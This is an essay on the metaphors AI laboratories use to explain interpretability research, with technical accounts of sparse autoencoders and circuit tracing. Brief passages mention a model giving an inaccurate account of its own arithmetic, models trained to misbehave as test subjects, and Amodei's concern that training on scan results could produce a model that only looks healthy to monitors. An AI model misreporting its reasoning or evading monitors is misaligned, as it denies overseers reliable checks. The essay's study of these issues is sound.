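# Biology, neuroscience and microscope metaphors in AI laboratories' accounts of how language models work

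## What researchers examine inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers design a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the program predicts text well. They can read the exact value of every setting but still cannot explain how the program works. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. AI laboratories present its results in *explainers*, texts for a general audience that accompany a technical paper. These explainers borrow images from other sciences, including a map of a mind, a microscope, a brain scan and the biology of a model.

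Researchers examine lists of numbers from inside the model, other lists that a second program computes from them, and what happens to the model's output when someone changes a few entries. How well a metaphor fits depends on the details of that work.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers usually break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are right. They can also start from a human concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it. Simple versions of this search detect only correlations, so what they find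 may play no role in producing the model's answer.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model works on *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and it produces new text one token at a time. Tokens can differ from the text a reader sees. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a model whose vocabulary has a special marker for capital letters, so the "DAG" at the end of an acronym becomes the lower-case token "dag".

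The tokens pass through a stack of layers in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using simple units called neurons. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer for one piece of text.

Reading an activation number by number doesn't reveal which concepts it represents. Anthropic's May 2024 explainer, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, says this is because each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

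One proposed cause is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. It assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a pattern of values across neurons. A space with three dimensions has room for only three directions at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if they only need to be *almost* at right angles. Such directions interfere with each other only slightly, and the overlap is tolerable because few concepts are present at once. A sentence about bridges, for example, is rarely also about immunology. This rarity also gives researchers some hope of separating the concepts again. Recovering a long list of concept strengths from a shorter list of neuron values is impossible in general, but it can work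 if nearly all the strengths are zero.

Superposition cannot fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which so few neurons could be active at once that no overlap was possible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They illustrate the reason with a network that has one on-off neuron and reads four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can give A's token a probability of 1 but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens for the other texts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the ambiguous neuron because it gives the lower loss. The team stopped trying to build models with readable neurons and began decomposing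 ordinary models after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active *features*. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers link to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The general technique goes by the name of dictionary learning, and its central formula is short:

activation ≈ bias + sum of (feature strength × feature direction)

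or, in symbols,

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation. The bias b and each direction dᵢ are lists of numbers that stay the same for every text, and each dᵢ has a geometric length of one. The strengths fᵢ(x) change from text to text.

To build one, researchers run the language model on a great deal of text and record the activations at a chosen layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. The autoencoder then handles each activation in two moves. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adding an offset and replacing any negative result with zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction and adds everything up, which gives a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the weights, offsets, directions and bias to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

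‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of the penalty.

A toy example shows how the two terms conflict. Suppose an activation has three numbers, (1.7, 3.0, 1.7), the bias is (0.5, 0, 0), and the dictionary has four features, one more than the activation has numbers.

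| Feature | Direction | Strength, description A | Strength, description B |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather | (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| bridges | (0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| cooking | (0, 0, 1) | 1.7 | 0 |
| San Francisco | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 2.0 |

Description A rebuilds the activation exactly. Description B gives (1.7, 3.0, 1.6), which misses the last number by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. But the strengths add up to 5.9 in A and 5.0 in B. With λ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.59 for A and 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51 for B, so training favors B, which describes the activation as a bridge in San Francisco, over A, which describes it as a bridge with some weather and some cooking. The activation's first number, 1.7, could not have distinguished the two descriptions, since weather and San Francisco both raise it, which makes it a small example of a polysemantic neuron. With λ at 0.01, the loss is 0.059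 for A and 0.060 for B, so training favors A. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the λ the researcher picked.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 of these were active, on average, for any one token. (Their penalty also multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the charge with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

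The training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so training produces a numbered list of directions without names. People or another model then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues checked labels by having Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well a description fitted the text on which a feature was active. Labelling is hard even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to stand for "the sum ends in 5", but it responded when the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9.

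Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They considered the discovery of similar features in different models to be some evidence for the first view.

### The replacement model and the attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a model at one layer but does not show how that state leads to the next one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each of which responds to its input in its own nonlinear way, so tracing an influence through an MLP layer means accounting for all of them. They address this problem with a *transcoder*. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

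Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea across layers. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The training objective still combines reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, now summed over all layers. Replacing the model's MLP layers with the transcoder, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, produces a *replacement model*. This is a more readable but imperfect copy of part of a model, which researchers study in place of the original. On a small 18-layer test model, the best copy produced the same next token as the original for only about half of a set of test prompts.

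The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the copy's error at every layer, and add the difference back as *error nodes*, which hold the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce, like the stray 0.1 in the toy case. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original. The corrected copy now gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this is little evidence that the features are accurate, since the error nodes supply whatever they miss. The copy can also reach the same output by a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a toy model in which the copy replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of shortcuts and got the same answers.

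The researchers use the corrected copy to compute an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. Each arrow has a number that measures the direct influence of one node on another. Because features replace the neurons and the attention patterns stay fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is the strength of the source times a weight. If a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its weight towards a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the arrow between them has the value 1.5. The values of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes cannot be interpreted, and they have arrows going out but none coming in, so they "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it.

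Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes it. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand to produce the diagrams in published papers, which have about six labelled boxes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph of its computation contained both a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" and a more direct path.

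The findings so far concerned the copy. To study the model itself, the team used an *intervention*, an experiment that adds, removes or swaps a feature inside the model and observes the change in its output. Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. In a more telling experiment, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had fixed their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to attribute the result to hindsight.

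Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, hosts their work. An open-source package, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graphs for models that have ready-made transcoders.

### How to judge an analogy

Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for comparisons like "a feature is a cell". The best-known version is in Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), which uses terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The standard illustration, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, compares gas molecules to billiard balls. The *positive analogy* consists of the properties they share, such as having mass. The *negative analogy* consists of the properties they are known not to share, such as colour, which billiard balls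 have and molecules do not. The *neutral analogy* consists of possible similarities that have not yet been established or ruled out, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls of the same cross-section would.

The neutral part of an analogy is useful in research because it gives rise to questions scientists can test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every neutral analogy should ideally end up classified as positive or negative. Until then, it supports very little. Hesse required the shared properties to be causally connected to the property one wants to infer, and she ruled out analogies that fail on some essential point, so a long list of resemblances is not enough. She also thought that a good analogy could give a hypothesis some confirmation, but the philosopher Paul Bartha thinks it can only show that an idea is plausible enough to investigate.

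A metaphor can guide research, explain a result or promise a future one, and each use needs a different test. A guiding metaphor can be useful even if it turns out to be false, provided it suggests experiments that could show that it is false. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the lines in their spectra for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), it is worse when a misleading analogy becomes entrenched, because researchers begin to produce data that fit it.

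An explanatory metaphor must meet a stricter standard, because its readers cannot run the experiments and tend to carry over whatever they associate with the familiar thing. It should therefore suggest only properties that the research has established. Lindsey and colleagues qualify their comparison of features to cells, adding in a note that cells are well defined while the idea of a feature is still fuzzy.

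Anthropic's 2024 explainer reports that when researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. The explainer also says that similar techniques might one day be used to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Anyone with access to the model could have checked the bridge result in May 2024, but the promise of monitoring cannot be judged until somebody has built such monitors and seen how well they work.

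## Which metaphors the laboratories have used, 2020 to 2026

### Microscopes and cells

Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues, all then at OpenAI, made the oldest of these comparisons in *Zoom In* (2020). They compared their work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, with early microscopy. They argued that a science can change when a new instrument shows its objects in finer detail, as the microscope did by revealing cells, and asked whether the study of neural networks had reached a similar, if more modest, point. The microscope stands for techniques that show what a neuron responds to, for instance by generating a picture that makes it fire strongly. The cells stand for features, which at that time were often single neurons. Small groups of features and the weights that connect them form *circuits*, and the paper proposed the study of circuits as a "cellular biology of deep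 learning".

Olah and colleagues also borrowed a way of arguing from biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two are still part of modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to make strong claims even at that risk, and they made three of their own: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They labelled all three speculative and described their evidence for the last as anecdotal. In the introduction they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of understanding a single vision model.

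The comparison with cells helped the team see why it matters whether different models have similar features. If every species had cells with different organelles, biologists might give up studying cells in general and concentrate on a few important species. Likewise, if each model had its own kinds of feature, researchers would have to study important models one by one. In Hesse's terms this is a neutral analogy, and researchers can test it by looking for the same features in several networks. The team had already found detectors for curved lines in four networks.

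Olah and colleagues also used the microscope metaphor to defend their field. They sensed that some researchers worried others found the work too qualitative to be scientific, and replied that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he saw through one. People could use the same history to defend a mistaken field as easily as a young one that lacks measurements.

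In April 2020 OpenAI gave the name Microscope to a website that shows what the neurons in eight vision networks respond to, using pictures. Analytics India Magazine quoted the site's explanation of the metaphor, in which a location in the network is where the user points the microscope and a technique is the lens. OpenAI called the networks "model organisms" because many researchers concentrate on the same few, as biologists do with a few species. The company did not warn about what the microscope might miss, but it claimed little for the tool, chiefly that looking up a neuron would take seconds instead of minutes and that other people could then check a claim such as "this neuron detects cars".

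### Maps, dictionaries and scans

By May 2024 researchers were applying these ideas to a commercial language model, and their main metaphor was a map. Despite the title *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic claimed only "a rough conceptual map" of Claude 3 Sonnet's internal states halfway through its computation. The metaphor is partly literal, because the researchers measured the distance between features based on which neurons each one involves. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature they found others for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*. The map shows which features resemble each other but not how the model uses them, as Anthropic acknowledged in its closing paragraphs, where it also wrote that the features were a small subset of the concepts in the model.

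The explainer uses two other metaphors. Anthropic extended the name "dictionary learning", which comes from older work in machine learning, into a comparison in which neurons are letters, features are words and internal states are sentences. This conveys that a single neuron means little by itself, but the comparison fails on order. A feature is a weighted sum of neurons, so their order doesn't matter as the order of letters in a word does. The other metaphor, a step from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V, describes only the engineering effort of moving from a toy model to a commercial one.

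Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers, opens by comparing the model with a human brain. It then likens dictionary learning to MRI and EEG, which measure brain activity. Later it extends the comparison to a hoped-for benefit, that Anthropic might use its findings to find and reduce risks and biases in a model, just as neuroscientists use theirs to treat neurological disorders. The last section opens with the caveat that the research is at an early stage. The sheet is unclear about what Anthropic had already done. It presents precise control of a model by amplifying features as a future possibility, but a few paragraphs later it describes a public demonstration in which Anthropic had done this with the bridge feature.

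Google DeepMind adopted the microscope metaphor in July 2024, when its *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download. The first paragraph describes such autoencoders as "a kind of 'microscope'". Further down, the team expressed substantial reservations, writing that researchers hope an autoencoder finds the features the model really uses, and that many of its 30 million features probably overlap. Someone looking at a cell through a microscope takes for granted that the cell is there, but the team did not claim to know this about features. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an introduction for beginners under the same team's name, adds an image from gardening or farming, describing language models as "grown, not designed".

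In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the next version, dropped the earlier qualifications around the microscope metaphor. It describes a tool that "acts as a microscope" and lets researchers see what models are "thinking about". The model's "brain" is now in quotation marks instead. The announcement also uses terms from software and accounting, as researchers are to "debug" and "audit" AI agents with the tool. The company's product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, adds a medical term, "diagnosing jailbreaks", where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model around its safety training.

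Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a discussion forum post for other researchers, uses quite different language from the public announcement, with no mention of a microscope, brain or thoughts. It lists autoencoders and transcoders by size and layer, and it contains two facts that the public announcement lacks. The team had "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders, and the cross-layer transcoders covered only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, although the single-layer tools covered all of them. The public announcement advertised "full coverage at scale" and mentioned cross-layer transcoders without that restriction.

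### "AI biology" and the papers behind it

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two technical papers and an explainer for both, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The explainer uses "AI microscope" for the method and "AI biology" for the findings. Anthropic wrote that it took inspiration from neuroscience, and it compared its interventions on the model to experiments that use electrical or magnetic currents to alter activity in one part of a brain.

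Lindsey and colleagues developed the comparison more fully in one of the papers. They compared the model to an organism and training to evolution, since in both cases a simple process produces intricate mechanisms. They also compared features to cells, the tools for finding features to a microscope, and the attribution graph to the "wiring diagram" that neuroscientists make of a brain. They presented the likeness between features and cells only as a hypothesis, and warned in a footnote against taking it "too literally".

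"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also uses the microscope to argue for its approach. It describes a microscope as a way to look at a model with few assumptions and be surprised, whereas other methods test an existing hypothesis. It argues too that a method, like a microscope, is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. The paper introduces the method's limits with the words "Like any microscope" and reports that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The cases in the paper come from that quarter. This caveat is unusually informative because it includes a figure and comes before the results.

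In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues described the same method almost entirely in engineering terms, such as "replacement model", "computational graph", "pruning", "interface" and "validation". The basic term "feature" is a partial exception, because they chose it with both the "feature detectors" of neuroscience and the "feature learning" of computer science in mind.

In the explainer, Anthropic told readers that it looks inside Claude and that its tools may produce artifacts. It did not tell them that the researchers trace the steps in a replacement model, which Lindsey and colleagues state before their first result. It also left out the success rate. Anthropic did say that the method captures "a fraction of the total computation" even on short prompts, but that fraction is not the success rate, because a method could capture a large part of the computation when it works and still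 work on only one prompt in four.

Anthropic also presented the findings as tidier than they were in the paper. It wrote that the model answers the Dallas prompt by combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", but Lindsey and colleagues had found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step one. Anthropic also wrote that Claude "plans ahead" for its rhymes, but the team found features for planned words in about half the poems it investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tools may have missed the plan.

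The two texts are closer on safety. Anthropic suggested that the methods might, "with future refinement", help to identify worrying reasoning that a model's answers do not reveal. Lindsey and colleagues wrote more bluntly that there was a very significant chance the present method would miss the computation that mattered, so a search that found no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

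Anthropic's explainer dropped rates and competing explanations from the paper, but its mental vocabulary was already there. Lindsey and colleagues also wrote about the model planning, working backwards from goals and reasoning "in its head", which they define in a note as within a single pass through the network.

### The scan as a hope

A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the field's goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In this comparison, the scan is a check-up on a finished model, the diseases are tendencies such as deception or power-seeking, and the drug is further training, after which another scan would show whether the treatment had worked. He also compared training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact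 structure. He credited Chris Olah, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, with the idea that developers grow these systems more than they build them.

Amodei wrote about the scan mainly as a hope, which he expected to come true within five to ten years. But at one point he wrote as if the scanner existed: "The MRI of interpretability can help us develop and refine interventions". He was referring to experiments that turn features up or down. His caveats appear in separate parts of the essay. The history section includes the estimate that researchers had found only a small fraction of a model's concepts. In the passage on regulation, he described the practice of "AI MRI" as "nascent and undeveloped" and gave this as a reason for governments not to require such scans yet.

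In a footnote, Amodei warned developers against training a model on its scan results, and even against consulting them too often during one training run, because the scan would gradually stop being an independent test. The doctor in his main text scans, treats and scans again. A doctor can do this safely because a tumour does not change its appearance in response to scan results, whereas training could produce a model that only looks healthy.

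### Thoughts, emotions and a workspace

In 2026 Anthropic's explainers compared parts of a model with parts of a mind. The most guarded of them, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), says that models "sometimes act like they have emotions" and that it may be natural for them to develop "internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology". "Emulates" leaves open whether the model feels anything, and "machinery" is an engineering term. The technical paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), opens just as carefully, saying that models sometimes "appear to exhibit" emotional reactions and reporting internal representations of emotion *concepts*.

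The leading metaphor of May 2026 was translation. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of Claude turns an activation into English text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. Anthropic likened activations to neural activity in the human brain and wrote that they "encode Claude's thoughts", which the subtitle describes turning into text. Anthropic explained that the comparison with translation is weak because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The researchers can check only how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, whereas anyone who knows both languages can check a translation from French. The closing section adds that the explanations can be wrong. One of them attributed a phrase about a white jacket to a text that did not contain it. Anthropic's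 researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* applied global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, to language models. The theory pictures the brain as specialist systems that work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a small shared channel that broadcasts it to the other systems. The paper compares a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word the model might say, to the shared channel, and the rest of the network to the specialists. Anthropic named this set of patterns the J-space.

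Anthropic stated in the introduction that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious in the way people are, or whether it feels anything. Near the end, the company described how Claude differs from a brain. Signals in a brain cycle back through the same circuits, whereas Claude's workspace develops over one pass through the layers. Claude's workspace also consists almost entirely of words, while a person's includes images and sounds as well. Anthropic also published commentaries by outside experts, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory.

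The explainer also uses "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, differently from how OpenAI used it in 2020. OpenAI applied it to ordinary networks that many people studied, while the explainer applies it to models that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained to misbehave so that they could test whether their tools would detect the misbehavior.

### From the instrument to the mind

The table lists the main images in order of date, with the undated information sheet placed beside the explainer whose results it describes.

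| Date | Source | What stands for what | Describes | Main caveat, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues | Microscope: visualisation techniques. Cells: features | Method, and hope for a new science | Claims are speculative (heading) |
| April 2020 | OpenAI, Microscope | Lens: technique. Model organisms: well-known vision networks | Method | None |
| May 2024 | Anthropic, map explainer | Map: features arranged by similarity. Words: features | Result | Small subset of concepts (near the end) |
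| Undated | Anthropic, information sheet | MRI and EEG: dictionary learning. Disorders: risks and biases | Method, then hope | Early stages (last section) |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Microscope: sparse autoencoders | Method | "A kind of" (opening); real features only a hope (body) |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, thoughts explainer | Microscope: circuit tracing. Biology: findings | Method and results | Partial view, possible artifacts (before the detailed findings) |
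| March 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues | Evolution: training. Cells: features. Wiring diagram: attribution graph | Method and hypothesis | Cells not literal (footnote); works on a quarter of prompts (before the results) |
| April 2025 | Amodei | MRI: future check-up. Disease: deception and other faults | Hope | Practice still undeveloped (passage on regulation) |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Microscope: autoencoders and transcoders. Brain: the whole model | Method | None on accuracy; lower research priority (forum post only) |
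| April 2026 | Anthropic, emotions explainer | Human psychology: internal machinery | Hypothesis | "Emulates" (opening) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, translation explainer | Translation: text generated from activations | Method | Explanations can be wrong (closing section) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, workspace explainer | Shared channel in the brain: the J-space | Result | No proof of experience (introduction); differences from brains (near the end) |

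The leading metaphors shifted from instruments to organisms to theories of the mind, but the older ones stayed in use and some of the newer ones appeared early. Olah and colleagues were already using cells as a metaphor in 2020, and "mind" was in a title by 2024. Google DeepMind was still using the microscope metaphor at the end of 2025, and Anthropic calls the technique behind its workspace result a lens.

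The metaphors changed in how much they imply about the model. Calling a sparse autoencoder a microscope describes what researchers do, and the description would be fair even if they saw very little. Comparing a model to an organism adds a claim about how it came to be the way it is. Comparing it to a global workspace goes further, because it implies a particular organisation in which some contents are available for many uses and others are not. That claim needs much more evidence, but it is also definite enough for critics to test.

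Anthropic describes a similar change on its interpretability team's web page. The team's early work "focused on mapping the internal mechanisms" of models, and it now increasingly applies its methods to understand "how they think and why they behave the way they do". The tools also changed over this period. The features of a sparse autoencoder need labels, while the methods of 2026 directly produce words, which are easy to call "thoughts".

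### The rival image of reverse engineering

Throughout this period, the same researchers also described their work as reverse engineering, which means taking a device apart to work out how it functions without its plans. OpenAI described the research around Microscope as "a project to reverse engineer neural networks" on the same page that used the model organism metaphor. Lindsey and colleagues named reverse engineering as their goal in the first paragraph of their introduction and first mentioned biology in the second. Some terms fit both metaphors. "Circuit" comes from electronics, but neuroscientists and systems biologists use it too. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that the two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" form a pattern that biologists call a coherent feedforward loop.

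The engineering and biology metaphors imply different standards of success. An engineer who understands a mechanism should be able to rebuild it. Olah and colleagues did this on a small scale when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it worked, and got a result that behaved much like the original. A biologist can make an important discovery about an organism without being able to build any part of it. A partial account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a few dozen prompts is therefore already progress by the biologist's standard, though it leaves most of the engineer's work undone.

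## The case for studying models as biologists study organisms

The main advocates of studying models as biologists study organisms are Chris Olah, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, all at Anthropic. They have better reasons for it than the fact that networks contain things called neurons. Batson told MIT Technology Review that the team's work is "very much a biological type of analysis", unlike maths or physics.

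In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he labelled a rough note, Olah recalls that he once thought the link between artificial networks and brains was superficial. He changed his mind because his team kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. For example, some neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text, responded to a subject whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Certain neurons in the human brain do much the same.

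### A simple process with intricate products

The principles of evolution are simple: organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the difference. Nobody could work out from these principles how a kidney filters blood, so people had to dissect kidneys to find out. Lindsey and colleagues see a similar problem in language models, because the training procedure people design is simple but produces complicated mechanisms that nobody designed.

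Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other works out its last digit, and together they give 95. Nobody programmed Claude to add, and one might have guessed that it had memorised many sums or that it carried the one, as taught at school. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one. Researchers would not have discovered the mechanism from the training procedure or from Claude's own account.

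Olah made a similar point at Cosyne 2026, a neuroscience conference in Lisbon, in reply to people who call language models "just prediction machines". *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's blog post about the conference, illustrates it with a machine that engineers optimise to stay in the air for as long as possible. Better springs and parachutes improve the score for a while, but eventually the machine has to fly to improve further. The objective stays the same throughout, so knowing it doesn't tell you whether the machine has a parachute or a wing. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism with the abilities of neural networks had landed on Earth. He thought everybody would be very eager to find out how it worked.

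In his 2021 note, Olah extends the comparison to the parts of a network. If two circuits compute nearly the same thing and one does it better, training reinforces the weaker one less and less until some other circuit takes over its neurons, much as a species loses its niche to a competitor. Olah also compares similar features appearing in separate networks to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution, as bats and dolphins did with echolocation. He notes that echolocation is an ability, whereas a feature is an internal part, so a closer parallel would be two species that independently came to use the same chemical.

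The comparison also has defects. Evolution works through mutations in large populations over many generations, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network. People also design more of a network than "nobody designed it" suggests. Many animals have repeated body segments, which presumably let a short stretch of DNA encode a large body, and many networks reuse one set of weights in many places. Evolution produced the segments, as Olah notes, but engineers usually decide where a network reuses its weights.

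Despite these defects, the comparison meets Hesse's requirement of a causal connection, at least for a modest conclusion. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, and training favours networks that predict well, but neither favours a mechanism because it is easy to understand. There is therefore no reason to expect a tidy mechanism in either case, and good reason to look inside. The argument doesn't support stronger conclusions, such as the idea that a network has an equivalent of cells.

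### Description before theory

Olah and colleagues drew partly on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, to decide what researchers should do once they can look inside a model. Kuhn thought that researchers in a field without a paradigm disagree about what to study, how to study it and what counts as a good result, and that they struggle to be productive. In 2020 the team found his description of such fields "eerily reminiscent" of their own. Five years later Lindsey and colleagues still called interpretability "pre-paradigmatic".

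Machine learning researchers had proposed a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and researchers in human-computer interaction had proposed testing explanations on users. Olah and colleagues objected that such standards tend to measure whether a method is useful, and wanted to ask instead, as a natural scientist would, whether its findings are true. Answering that question requires small claims. If researchers understand a circuit of a dozen features, they should be able to predict what will happen when someone changes one of its weights, and an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong. The team accepted that a true statement about a circuit covers very little of what a model does.

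The team's best example of what patient description can find is a family of neurons it named high-low frequency detectors. Each one responds when an image has fine detail on one side and blurry texture on the other. The neurons puzzled the team at first, but they turned out to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. A researcher who searched the network for each item on a list of human concepts would have missed them, because nobody had thought to look for such a feature.

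Olah's note compares this stage of the field to early anatomy. Distinctive patterns of weights in the later layers are like tissues, parts of a network that specialise in one task are like regions of the brain, and the innumerable features and circuits are like tiny veins. Olah acknowledges that most of these comparisons are only suggestive, but one idea borrowed from biology has proved useful. Biologists who study how genes switch each other on and off look for *motifs*, small patterns of connection that recur throughout a large network, because anyone who understands a motif once can recognise it everywhere. Olah and his collaborators found motifs in vision models too. In one, the network repeats a circuit at many orientations, so understanding the circuit at one angle nearly explains the rest. He estimates that this motif can simplify some early vision circuits by as much as fifty times.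 The biologists' standard methods for finding motifs are harder to apply to artificial networks, because they rely on most possible connections being absent, and in an artificial network most are present.

*Interpretability through two lenses* quotes the physicist Bill Bialek, who describes physics as partly a search for simple and universal principles and biology as partly a celebration of complexity and diversity. On this account, physicists would ideally find an equivalent of the second law of thermodynamics for language models. The physics approach has already succeeded with scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and the amount of training. Researchers can use these laws to forecast how well the next model will predict text, but not to explain how it will add 36 and 59, a question that only the biological approach can address at present.

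Studying models as biologists study organisms may produce descriptions that never add up to a theory. Lindsey and colleagues give some grounds for this worry. They write that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, and that their account of a mechanism almost always left something out. One would expect this if models resemble organisms, but also if features were the wrong units to describe. A longer catalogue of features would not by itself distinguish between these explanations.

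### Discoveries as the test of an instrument

Lindsey and colleagues ask readers to judge their method by its discoveries, as one would a microscope. This standard is more defensible than the method's success on only a quarter of their prompts might suggest, because they offer their cases as *existence proofs*, evidence that a certain mechanism operates somewhere. One well-tested counterexample refutes the claim that language models only ever repeat memorised associations, even if the method failed on many other prompts. The success rate matters a great deal for judging how common the mechanism is, and on that question the team concedes that its examples are a biased sample and that it cannot guarantee anything beyond them.

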